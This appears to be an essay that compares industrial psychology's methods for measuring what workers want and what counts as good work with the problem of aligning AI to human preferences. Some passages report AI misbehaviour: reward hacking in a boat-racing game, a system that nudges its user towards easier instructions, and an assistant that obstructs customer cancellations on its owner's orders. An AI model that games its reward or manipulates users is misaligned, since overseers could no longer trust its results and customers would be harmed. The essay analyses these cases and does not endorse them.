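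Vroom's objection weakens the interviews as evidence for the two-factor theory, but doesn't show that the theory is false. A better test is to measure people's satisfaction with each feature of their jobs and with their jobs overall, then see which features go with overall satisfaction or dissatisfaction. That way, nobody has to say what caused their feelings. Researchers who repeated Herzberg's interviews tended to find his two groups, while those who used such questionnaires tended not to. Critics concluded that the theory depended on Herzberg's interview method.

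### Policy capturing, step by step

Questionnaires have their own problems, one of which is that people can call everything important without having to choose between them. In *Job satisfaction and motivation of health workers in public and private sectors*, health workers in two Indian states rated how important various characteristics were in an ideal job. Good income came third from the bottom, but this did not mean that people thought it unimportant, because more than 75% of the ratings for nearly every characteristic were in the top two of five categories.

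Policy capturing avoids this by having people judge whole jobs instead of single features. Researchers choose some features and write job descriptions in which these vary independently, for example by pairing high pay with dull work as often as with interesting work. In real jobs, high pay and interesting work often go together, so an applicant's choice doesn't show which of them was the attraction.

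The second step is to collect one person's judgements of all the descriptions. The invented ratings below show how an applicant might score eight jobs from 0 to 100.

| Salary | Work | Contract | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | Routine | One year | 22 |
| £30,000 | Routine | Permanent | 28 |
| £30,000 | Varied | One year | 38 |
| £30,000 | Varied | Permanent | 52 |
| £36,000 | Routine | One year | 52 |
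| £36,000 | Routine | Permanent | 58 |
| £36,000 | Varied | One year | 68 |
| £36,000 | Varied | Permanent | 82 |

The third step is a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the ratings from the features. Each combination appears exactly once here, so we can do it by hand. The four jobs with the higher salary have an average rating of 65 and the other four have an average of 35, so the higher salary is worth 30 points. In the same way, varied work is worth 20 points and a permanent contract is worth 10. The fitted formula is

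rating = 20 + 30 × (higher salary) + 20 × (varied work) + 10 × (permanent contract)

where each bracket is 1 if the job has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

Finally, we compare these weights with the ones the applicant reports. Suppose we ask her to divide 100 points among the three features by how much each matters to her, and she gives 20 to salary, 50 to varied work and 30 to the contract. On the same scale, the fitted weights are 50 for salary, 33 for varied work and 17 for the contract. She judged the jobs as if salary mattered most, although she says varied work does.

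In 1978, Feldman and Arnold compared how graduate business students judged jobs with what the students said mattered to them. Pay and benefits counted for more in the students' judgements than in their own accounts. Rynes and colleagues would expect a difference in this direction, and judging jobs didn't require the students to admit that they cared about money.

### How far to trust the fitted weights

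The fitted weights depend on what the researchers put in the descriptions, so it would be a mistake to treat them as what the applicant really wants and her own report as an error. If the higher salary had been £33,000, and every extra pound was worth the same to her, the weight on salary would have been 15, and varied work would have had the largest weight. A claim that salary matters more than varied work only makes sense for a particular difference in salary and a particular difference in the work.

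A single weight can also hide how features combine. A permanent contract adds six points to a routine job and 14 to a varied one, presumably because she would like to keep an interesting job for longer. The formula uses the average, 10, for both kinds of job, so it is wrong by two points for every job in the table.

Some people don't add up features. An applicant might reject every job below a certain salary and then choose the most interesting of the rest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) therefore allow for such strategies when they compare how people chose with how they say they chose. Otherwise, researchers could blame people for misreporting weights they never used.

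The data may also be too limited to estimate the weights well. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected by chance. This may mean that most people didn't know their own reasons, but 27 choices are not many from which to estimate nine weights, so some people's rankings may have been more accurate than the model's estimates.

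In a discrete choice experiment, which is closely related to policy capturing, people choose between descriptions instead of rating them. *Re-aligning Incentives to Address Informal Payments in Tanzania Public Health Facilities* reports one with health workers in which a salary top-up accounted for 34% of the total effect of all six attributes, more than any other. Time off for private practice, which is another way to earn money, accounted for 26%, and supervision for only 4%. These results differ sharply from the Indian ratings, but the studies weren't designed to be compared. The workers lived in different countries, and the Tanzanian experiment was about payments, so several of its attributes involved money. At most, the contrast fits the pattern that Feldman and Arnold found when the same people answered both ways.

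These are also choices between imaginary jobs, which people can accept without having to do them. Orife (1974), in *A Study of Selected Factors Influencing Job Preference*, instead studied decisions that employees had made in real workplaces, hoping for more convincing evidence. Real decisions have consequences, but employees can only choose from what their employer offers, and the job features are mixed together again. With either kind of choice, researchers can't use a regression to distinguish what people want from a mistake they make consistently.

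### What the methods offer to discovery

Each of these methods tends to go wrong in a partly predictable direction. People rank pay low when asked what matters to them, but high when they guess what matters to others. When they explain good and bad times, they give themselves too much credit for the good ones. When they judge descriptions, the answer depends on how much the researchers varied each feature.

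This makes agreement between methods more valuable than a lot of data from any one method. Suppose the owner of the mail-order firm says she most wants accuracy in replies to customers, her stories of bad weeks are about wrong information, and accuracy also has the largest weight when she judges drafts that vary separately in accuracy, warmth and length. No single bias would easily produce all three results, so the assistant can be fairly confident. A second questionnaire would add much less, because whatever distorted her answers to the first would probably distort the second too.

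It is also useful to notice when people's choices conflict with what they say they want, though the conflict doesn't show which to trust. If the owner says that warmth matters most but consistently picks the shortest draft, the assistant knows what to ask her about. She may be choosing carelessly because she is in a hurry, she may think that customers find short replies warmer, or she may have discovered that warmth matters less to her than she thought. People usually understate their interest in pay, but we can't infer from this how much to add to a particular person's answer, and this research provides no general correction.

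The methods for designing and comparing questions carry over to AI more easily than the findings do. Developers who train a reward model usually have people compare replies that a system happens to produce. If the more accurate replies are also longer, developers can't tell from the choices whether people preferred accuracy or length. A policy-capturing design would separate the two by varying them independently, but the replies would have to be written specially.

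But researchers still have to decide which features to vary. *Preferences for work arrangements*, a more recent choice experiment, took six from earlier research: earnings, job security, training, flexible scheduling, the company's prestige and the mix of men and women in the team. It can estimate the importance of these, but not of a kind supervisor or a short journey to work. When researchers let employees describe in their own words what they like best about their jobs, flexible arrangements and work–life balance come up most often, and many people mention the actual tasks. Jurgensen's list included hours and type of work, but applicants could not tell him about anything he had left out.

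The findings are also about jobs, which are a small part of what people value. If an applicant gives up £6,000 for more varied work, we learn something about how she wants to spend her working day, but not how much risk she would accept on behalf of her children or what she thinks she owes to strangers. *How personal values shape job seeker preference* comes closer to such questions by relating broad values, such as benevolence, achievement and power, to the organisations that attract people, but it still studies those values through people's interest in employers. A system that acts for people outside work would need evidence about choices that employers have had no reason to study.

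## Are people's wants the right aim, and whose wants count?

Even if we knew exactly what people want, we would still have to decide whether an AI system should give it to them. Imagine that the owner of the mail-order firm also sells a monthly tea subscription, and that she wants the assistant to make cancelling so tedious that customers give up. She has thought it over and still wants this, knowing that customers will lose money and resent it. The assistant works out what she wants and does it every time. Discovery, specification and adoption have all succeeded, but many people would not call this assistant aligned.

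The first premise of the reduction claim is that an AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it acts for want. The tea subscription case threatens this premise because what the owner wants is clear. If the premise is false, knowing what people want is not enough for alignment, even if the engineering turns out to be easy.

### Why each kind of want can mislead

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers the possible aims one at a time. An AI that took instructions literally would repeat the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. An AI that followed the user's intentions would avoid this mistake, but the owner of the tea business fully intends what she asks for.

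People's choices can reveal preferences for things that hurt them, such as Gopnik's preference for scrolling through bad news. Shen and colleagues list two more of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences. One is that people have preferences about how others behave, so an AI that satisfied every preference a man's choices revealed might help him run his neighbours' lives. The other is that preferences adapt to circumstances. An employee whose managers have passed her over for promotion for ten years may stop wanting one, and a job satisfaction survey would then record her as content.

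Aiming at informed preferences would probably save Midas and might help the employee. It doesn't help the tea customers, because the owner is neither ignorant nor confused. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Better information and reasoning directly address only the first two faults.

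Gabriel traces the difficulty to the distinction between facts and values. We can't work out what an AI ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, since they could be wrong. Training a system on examples of good conduct doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to choose the examples and decide whether to leave out people who behave appallingly. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than concluding that philosophers should find the true morality and build it into AI.

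He also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories based on producing as much happiness as possible. It suits rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would increase the total. The choice of method may therefore limit which values anyone can specify.

### The reasons behind a preference

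*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor guide even when an assistant serves only one well-meaning person. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Suppose the owner prefers one draft reply to another. She may like it because it is honest or because it is kind. The assistant can't tell which from the ranking, so it doesn't know whether she would want an honest reply that is unkind.

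Philosophers call concepts such as "honest" and "kind" thick because they describe something and judge it at the same time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to model how people use these concepts. In their account, a person making a decision first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides.

People sometimes can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. She may find neither better, yet not think them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one should make her prefer it, but she would probably be as torn as before. A reward function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are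 either equal or one is larger.

They accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. For an assistant that helps someone with many parts of life over many years, they propose aiming instead for norms that suit the assistant's role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. A decent customer-service worker doesn't trap people in subscriptions, whatever the boss wants, and on this view an AI in the same job shouldn't either.

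The proposal handles the tea subscription well because many roles already include duties to outsiders. But roles can have bad norms. Employers, for example, have often thought it part of a good secretary's job to lie about where the boss was. That is presumably why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate the norms rather than simply inherit them. Yet we would still have to discover what people would agree to. We would ask them what any assistant in this job should do, whereas the training data for a reward model comes from asking people which of two replies they like.

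Values may be open to investigation in the same way. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's definition of values too vague to use and defines them as the criteria people use when choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask someone which criteria guided a real choice. So the case against preferences doesn't show that studying people is useless, although knowing someone's criteria doesn't tell us whether those criteria are good.

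### Do informed preferences already include values?

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that these objections assume a crude idea of wanting. A person who knew more and reasoned better would understand her own reasons, notice what she owes to others, and want the assistant to respect both. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an ideal of this kind in 2004, and *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) quotes his account of what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

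How well this reply works depends on what "reasoning better" means. If it means having the facts and avoiding contradictions, the owner can reason better and still want to trap her customers. If it also means giving their interests proper weight, she can't, but only because the definition now includes a moral view. That makes the premise about wants much easier to defend, but it also makes those wants much harder to discover, because we can't learn how much weight is proper from any record of what she says or does.

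More thought may also leave some gaps in people's preferences. The would-be emigrant might never rank freedom against security, and if people construct some preferences when asked, two equally careful ways of thinking could lead her to different answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still treat informed preferences as an aim, but only where such preferences are available.

The reply is weakest when several people are involved, because the owner and a customer could both be perfectly informed and still want the same £20. Yudkowsky's ideal adds the condition that we "had grown up farther together", which seems to rely on a shared upbringing to bring people's wishes closer. That may be a reasonable hope, but it is a guess about how people would change rather than a finding about them.

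### Alignment without moral improvement

Some people who work on AI risk accept cases like the tea subscription but deny that these cases bear on alignment. In their view, an aligned AI tries to do what its user wants, and improving those wants is a worthwhile but separate project.

This view often comes with a prediction that if aligned AI makes people richer, they will probably spend the new wealth much as they spend their income now. They spend most of that income on themselves, their families and their friends, and many who dislike animal suffering still eat meat. Companies have little reason to sell an assistant that works for humanity in general, just as few employers would hire a person who did. An assistant that works for its user might still obey the law and ordinary moral rules, but only the ones that actual people support.

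The narrow definition has the advantage of letting us say what went wrong. When the assistant obstructs a cancellation on the owner's orders, the engineers have done their job and the owner is at fault. If alignment meant doing what is right, nobody could call a system aligned until philosophers had settled what is right.

But the narrow definition also makes the reduction claim less important. It would then be a claim about how to build an obedient assistant, and a more obedient assistant is worse for customers if its owner wants to cheat them. The prediction is also less secure than the definition, because spending is only one sign of what people want. An owner who traps her own customers in subscriptions might still vote for a law against the practice, because she wants her suppliers' assistants to let her cancel.

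### The operator and everybody else

Korinek and Balwit call the two sides of this dispute direct alignment and social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others. It has social alignment when it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects, including through externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them or been compensated for them.

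One of their examples shows why it matters whose goals we consider. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. In one version, this dismays him. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he finds out and carries on, so direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed. The program and its effects may be the same in both versions.

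Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into identifying the operator's goals, conveying them to the system, and getting the system to turn them into the right actions. These steps roughly match discovery, specification and adoption, though the third step is broader than adoption because it also covers failures caused by ordinary bugs or unfamiliar conditions. Social alignment involves the same steps, but starts with identifying society's goals instead of the operator's.

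That would be one more thing to discover if society had a complete ranking of the options, but it may not have one even when every member does. Suppose three warehouse workers vote on how the assistant should arrange their shifts.

| Worker | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Early | Late | Rotating |
| Ben | Late | Rotating | Early |
| Cara | Rotating | Early | Late |

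Of three workers, Anna and Cara prefer early shifts to late ones, Anna and Ben prefer late shifts to rotating ones, and Ben and Cara prefer rotating shifts to early ones. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though the assistant knows exactly what each worker wants. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, any voting rule that meets a few modest conditions either sometimes runs into such problems or lets one person decide everything.

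Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking. Nearly everyone agrees that saving lives is good and that actively discriminating against minorities is bad, and they call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict such agreements. A firm's AI may take customers from a rival, because society allows competition, but it may not break the law to do so. The partial ranking doesn't cover questions on which people disagree, and those have to be settled through politics. In their view, even an operator who sincerely tries to serve everybody cannot replace politics, because he becomes a dictator whenever society's preferences differ from his idea of them.

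### How far people disagree about AI

The more things people disagree about, the less a partial ranking can settle. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked for disagreement in PRISM, an earlier survey in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. A researcher recorded which values each answer mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of answers, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter.

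The low figures don't show that most people reject the other values. The answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote down what came to mind, and someone who didn't mention politeness probably wasn't asking for rudeness. Conflicting requests are better evidence of disagreement. Of the people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Some asked for emotional support, while another person called the idea "very creepy". Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often because they saw them as censorship.

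People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted every side of a question so they could make up their own minds, others wanted the consensus of experts, and a few wanted facts that might be unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant can't always provide all three. The exact percentages are uncertain because a second person who recorded the values in a sample of the answers agreed only moderately with the first (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

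Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that language models still invent facts although users clearly demand accuracy, and they suggest that current training methods fail to identify what people want. This seems wrong, because developers don't need a survey to know that users dislike invented facts. The problem probably lies in specification or adoption, so the example counts against the claim that alignment reduces to working out what people want.

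Some of the disagreement may be easy to accommodate with personal settings. Many people distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it could do on request, so one person's assistant can be chatty while another's is curt. Personal settings don't help when people disagree about whether an assistant may do things that affect other people, such as spreading misinformation.

Developers can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares how more than 1,200 people and 23 leading models resolved conflicts between two values. The human majorities ranged from 52% to 74%. On the conflicts where most of the models' answers matched the human majority, 87% to 99% of the models' answers did.

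Always giving the majority's answer can be reasonable when an assistant doesn't know which view a user holds. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question. If the assistant always gives the majority's answer, it suits 60% of them. If it chooses at random in the same 60 to 40 proportion, it suits only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. But always siding with the majority gives the same 40% an answer that doesn't suit them every time, and anyone who looked only at the models' answers would think that the question was nearly settled.

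### When the system changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems change people's wants as well as trying to serve them. They cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what users saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither study directly measured what people want, but both make it plausible that a system someone uses every day could affect that too.

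Kanwal and Tran put the person's preferences inside the mathematical model of the world, where the system's actions can alter them:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is what the person wants and b is what she believes, all at time t. The system's action is a, and m is the way designers have arranged the interaction, for instance which options appear first. In the formula, what she will want next depends partly on what the system does now. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward is usually fixed and the system only has to find it.

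Suppose the owner likes long, thoughtful replies to customers, and the assistant can write one that satisfies her 60% of the time. It could also get her used to short replies, which would then satisfy her 90% of the time. Changing her is the better policy if we judge by the wants she will have at the end, but it may be a failure if we judge by the wants she has now. Learning her wants more accurately would not help, because we would still have to decide which of them count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which a system that optimizes for its total reward persuades its user to give it easier instructions.

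A very cautious rule would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test and that the rule would often recommend it. They would rather let the system influence people within limits on how much a person's short-term wants conflict with her deeper commitments and how much she would regret the outcome, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

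A system could get around the second limit by changing her so thoroughly that she regretted nothing. Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation, which would help if manipulation could be defined well enough. Each limit also needs a number for how much conflict or regret to tolerate. Basing that number on her preferences would be circular, because the system may change them.

### Whose wants did industrial psychology serve?

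Employers were paying researchers to find out what workers wanted long before anyone surveyed chatbot users. The historian Loren Baritz argued in *The Servants of Power* (1960), a history of social science in American industry, that these researchers served managers while claiming to study workers.

His charge is easy to understand given how surveys work. A manager pays for the survey, approves the questions and decides what to do with the answers. If staff say they want recognition, she can offer them praise instead of a rise. Herzberg's conclusion that better pay only removes dissatisfaction would suit an employer who didn't want to raise pay, whether or not Herzberg intended this. And a gas company that knows what applicants look for in a job can mention those things in its advertisements.

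Industrial psychologists have a reasonable defence. Managers and workers both gain from safer machines and from selection that puts people in jobs they can do. Asking workers what they want at least gives them a chance to correct their managers, and at Citibank the managers were badly wrong about what motivated their staff. An employer's funding doesn't make a finding false, and a trade union can use the same finding in a pay claim.

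The defence works best when the two sides want compatible things. When workers want more money and managers want lower costs, it matters a great deal who commissioned the research and who can act on it. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, a psychologist who works for managers may be directly aligned with them, while the workers rely on unions, laws and the psychologist's conscience to protect their interests.

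Baritz's complaint also applies to AI, because the people whose wants a researcher studies need not be the people the research serves. A company that trains an assistant on its customers' choices may learn in great detail what they want, then use that knowledge to please them or to sell them things they will regret buying. The data and statistical methods could be the same in both cases, so the company's success in learning what customers want doesn't show how it uses that knowledge.

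Even a settlement that gave managers and workers what they each wanted could leave something out. Some philosophers value work partly because it teaches people to cooperate with others they might never otherwise meet, a skill democracies need. Technology affects how well work teaches this, whether or not anyone intends it to. An assembly line, for example, coordinates hundreds of people but makes it hard for them to talk to each other.

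The assistant at the mail-order firm could have a similar effect. Before it arrived, the packers had to ask the office staff about unusual orders, and the two groups got to know each other that way. Now each packer asks the assistant because it is quicker. They all prefer this, and the owner likes the savings. After a year, the two groups hardly speak, and when the courier goes on strike, nobody knows whom to ask for help. The staff might well have voted against this outcome if someone had described it in advance. But the assistant learned from their choices one question at a time, and each time, the packer did want the quickest answer.

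## Why is it hard to write down what good work is?

The packers at the mail-order firm used to ask the office staff about unusual orders, which was useful but in nobody's job description. The owner didn't notice when this stopped until the courier went on strike. Suppose she has now thought hard and decided what she wants from everyone who answers her customers, human or machine. She still has to write it down in a form that others can work from and that lets her tell good work from bad.

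Industrial psychologists met this problem as soon as they began to select workers. A selection test is useful only if the people who score well go on to do the job well, so checking a test requires a measure of how well people do the job. Psychologists call that measure the criterion, and the difficulty of finding a good one is the criterion problem. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of work on it and observed that most, if not all, of the field's pioneers took it up.

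### Good cadets and good pilots

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how psychologists developed tests to choose pilots during the Second World War, when the American armed forces had to train huge numbers of them. The psychologists checked the tests against a convenient criterion, whether a cadet completed advanced training. For this research, the Army sent 1,311 applicants to pilot training regardless of aptitude. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest.

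Captain John Jenkins and his colleagues in the Navy wanted to know whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. They asked 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

This doesn't prove that the tests were useless for combat. The weakest candidates had already failed training, so the pilots who reached the Pacific differed less in whatever the tests measured, which alone would lower the correlation. Pilots may also have nominated their friends, but the Army reached the same conclusion using other evidence, including photographs of air strikes, so popularity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The forces had excellent evidence that they were choosing good cadets, but very little that those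 cadets would become good combat pilots.

In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the complete final goal of selecting or training someone the "ultimate criterion". Nobody can measure it directly. Any practical measure leaves out some of what makes performance good, which is called criterion deficiency, and includes things that aren't part of it, which is called criterion contamination. The National Research Council illustrates both with military training grades. These come largely from written tests, so they may depend more on verbal ability than the job does, and they may not reflect how well trainees handle equipment.

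SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the American society of industrial psychologists, adds two more faults from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor, and the owner's customer score could have all four.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example from the customer score |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The measure omits part of good work | Customers fill in the form before they learn whether the answer was right |
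| Contamination | The measure includes something else | A late courier lowers the score of whoever answers the complaint |
| Scale unit bias | Equal steps on the scale are not equal differences in the work | Going from two stars to three takes much more than going from four to five |
| Distortion | The parts have the wrong weights | Friendliness counts for as much as accuracy |

Even with a careful test of the work itself, someone has to decide how much each task counts. When the Marine Corps tested riflemen on practical tasks, firing a rifle made up 25% of the total score, and twelve areas of basic infantry duty together made up 60%. Among those twelve, land navigation counted three times as much as hand grenades. Handling the squad's automatic weapon also counted heavily, but the test did not measure it well. When men took that part twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.20.

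There is also no perfect measure to check the others against. Psychologists can measure job performance in many ways, and *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) treats the choice between them as a central problem of personnel research. Viswesvaran and Ones (2005) point out that even "objective" company records depend on somebody's judgement about what to record.

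Deficiency has two different causes. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* counts a measure as deficient if it omits something, whether or not the researchers knew about it. The owner has a problem of discovery if she has never noticed that customers value a reply from someone who remembers them, and a problem of specification if she has noticed but can't find a way to score it. The resulting form would look the same in both cases.

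### From lists of tasks to critical incidents

The usual first step towards a better criterion is job analysis. An analyst watches people work, interviews them and their supervisors, and lists the job's tasks. People who know the job then rate how often each task comes up and how much it matters. From this the analyst works out what skills the job requires and what a measure of performance should cover. Coverage matters because a measure is valid only if it includes the job's main dimensions, as Murphy and Kroeker (1988) note about military jobs in *Dimensions of Job Performance*.

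A list of tasks can be complete and still not tell anyone how to do them well. The owner's list might include "reply to complaints", which covers both the reply that keeps a customer and the one that loses her. In 1954 the psychologist John Flanagan, who had led the Army's wartime research on aircrew, published a way to fill this gap. His critical incident technique collects reports of particular occasions on which someone's behaviour clearly helped or harmed the work. It has five steps:

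1. Agree on the general aim of the activity. Flanagan thought that nobody could call behaviour effective without knowing what it was for. The owner and her supervisors might agree that customer service exists to solve problems so that people order again.
2. Decide who will observe, in which situations, and how large an effect on the aim an action must have to count.
3. Collect the incidents. The owner could ask each supervisor to recall the last time a reply clearly kept or lost a customer, what led up to it, and exactly what the employee did.
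4. Sort the incidents into categories of behaviour, such as "checks the stock before promising a date".
5. Interpret and report the results, including any limits that come from who was asked and about what.

Flanagan suggested that researchers could stop collecting incidents when another hundred added only two or three new kinds of critical behaviour. The rule is sensible, but meeting it shows only that the observers have run out of new things to report. They can't describe situations that haven't happened yet, and they tend to remember dramatic incidents, so they may not mention a clerk who copies 5,000 addresses correctly.

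Still, stories about what somebody did contain detail that general adjectives leave out. Supervisors who all want "good judgement" may discover, when they compare incidents, that one of them means refusing doubtful refunds and another means granting them. The technique can therefore help them find out what they mean by good work as well as write it down. Observers also usually describe other people's behaviour, so they have less reason to take the credit than Herzberg's engineers and accountants did.

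### Help that nobody lists

Some useful work is missing from job descriptions because it doesn't belong to any particular job. In the 1990s the psychologists Walter Borman and Stephan Motowidlo separated task performance, the work that distinguishes one job from another, from contextual performance, which supports the organisation around that work. Contextual performance includes putting in extra effort, volunteering for work outside one's own job, helping colleagues, following rules when it is inconvenient, and defending the organisation's aims. A packer who spots a wrong address on someone else's parcel shows good contextual performance, even though this doesn't improve her own packing.

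The best evidence that organisations rely on such unlisted work comes from employees who withdraw it. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. American air traffic controllers did this in the summer of 1968, when their union told them to keep strictly to the official distances between aircraft. Long delays followed at busy airports.

The delays show that the written rules didn't describe how the controllers normally got the work done. The usual practice wasn't necessarily better in every respect, because the controllers may have been giving up some safety for speed. If so, the authorities wanted both the safety set out in the rulebook and the speed of daily practice, and nobody had written down how to trade them off.

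An employer can add the missing items to the job description. The owner could require her packers to help colleagues, but then she would need to measure helpfulness. If she counts how often packers offer help, she may get many offers that nobody needs. She could instead ask supervisors to rate helpfulness from their impressions, but the ratings would include any errors the supervisors make.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

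A deficient measure may do little harm while nobody has much reason to exploit it. In *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, Viswesvaran and Ones report that employees who do well on one dimension of job performance tend to do well on others. The owner might therefore learn something about accuracy by counting messages answered. But the correlation between volume and accuracy could disappear once she pays people by the message, because they would have a reason to hurry.

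The management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of this kind in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it tracked returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers were likely to complain, while overpaid customers often just cashed the cheque, so new employees soon learned the saying "when in doubt, pay it out".

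The same company gave outstanding employees a 5% rise and nearly everyone else 4%. An employee who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Outstanding work was therefore worth one percentage point and good attendance four or five, and Kerr observed that the company got good attendance.

His other company was a manufacturer, where he surveyed employees about what their superiors would approve of. Many in the lower ranks expected approval for conforming and avoiding risks, although the firm's leaders hoped for bolder behavior. This is weaker evidence than the insurance case because it concerns what employees believed about rewards. But employees act on these beliefs, so a firm that values boldness can still fail to get it.

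Kerr blamed such failures partly on a fascination with objective criteria and partly on the attention that highly visible behaviour attracts. He also allowed for hypocrisy, where the organisation gets what it really wants and only claims to hope for something else. This matters for the reduction claim because, if the insurer secretly cared more about avoiding complaints than about accuracy, its measure was fine and its stated preference was misleading.

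AI developers have had the same experience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it with the game's points. It learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. As with the Roomba that drove backwards, the designers already knew what they wanted.

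### When harder work is worth less

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why paying for what is easy to measure can make things worse. An agent has several tasks and limited effort, and the principal can measure some tasks better than others. A strong reward for the easily measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward takes time away from teaching skills such as creative problem-solving.

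Suppose an employee of the mail-order firm divides her day between answering more messages (quantity) and answering them well (quality), and the value of her work to the owner is

value = √(hours on quantity) + √(hours on quality)

The square roots mean that each extra hour on one task adds less than the hour before. On a fixed salary, she works for six hours and divides them evenly, which gives a value of √3 + √3, or 3.46. The owner then starts paying her per message. She works for ten hours, all on quantity, and the value falls to √10, or 3.16. If she had divided the ten hours evenly, the value would have been 4.47.

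The owner now gets four more hours of work but less value. In this example, hours spent only on quantity are worth half as much as hours divided evenly, so the employee would have to work twelve hours to match the value of her old six. Anyone who looked only at the number of messages would think the new scheme was a great success.

The argument for a fixed salary depends on the employee doing some good work without a bonus. Most employees do, for reasons such as pride, habit and the wish to keep their jobs. A machine that learns everything from its reward has no such motives, so weakening the reward might only make it do less. Language models are a partial exception, because they also learn from human writing, and light training on a reward may leave more of that learning in place.

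Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a more limited lesson for AI. Someone who wants a robot to fetch coffee also wants it not to hurt anyone on the way, so what looks like one task is at least two. Designers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but will find it hard to reward making room for other drivers. They may then have to reward speed less than they could, so that a weak and unreliable reward for making room still has some effect.

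### What happens as the measure rises

In Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the agent's effort is limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if a robot keeps improving a fixed, incomplete measure for as long as it can. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force her to trade them off. She can tell the robot about only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the score on those J attributes.

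One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so the value of the site is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The designer mentions only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, the site could develop like this:

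| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the measure works. The site has plenty of diversity and little revenue, so giving up some diversity for more revenue is a good trade. After the middle stage, the same kind of trade loses more than it gains, but the measured score keeps rising. A designer who tested the measure early would have found that it tracked what she wanted.

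Here the damage stops at 14.1, because the site can free up no more room for revenue once diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome is much worse under two conditions. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then the robot eventually pushes the true value to or below any level we choose, however low.

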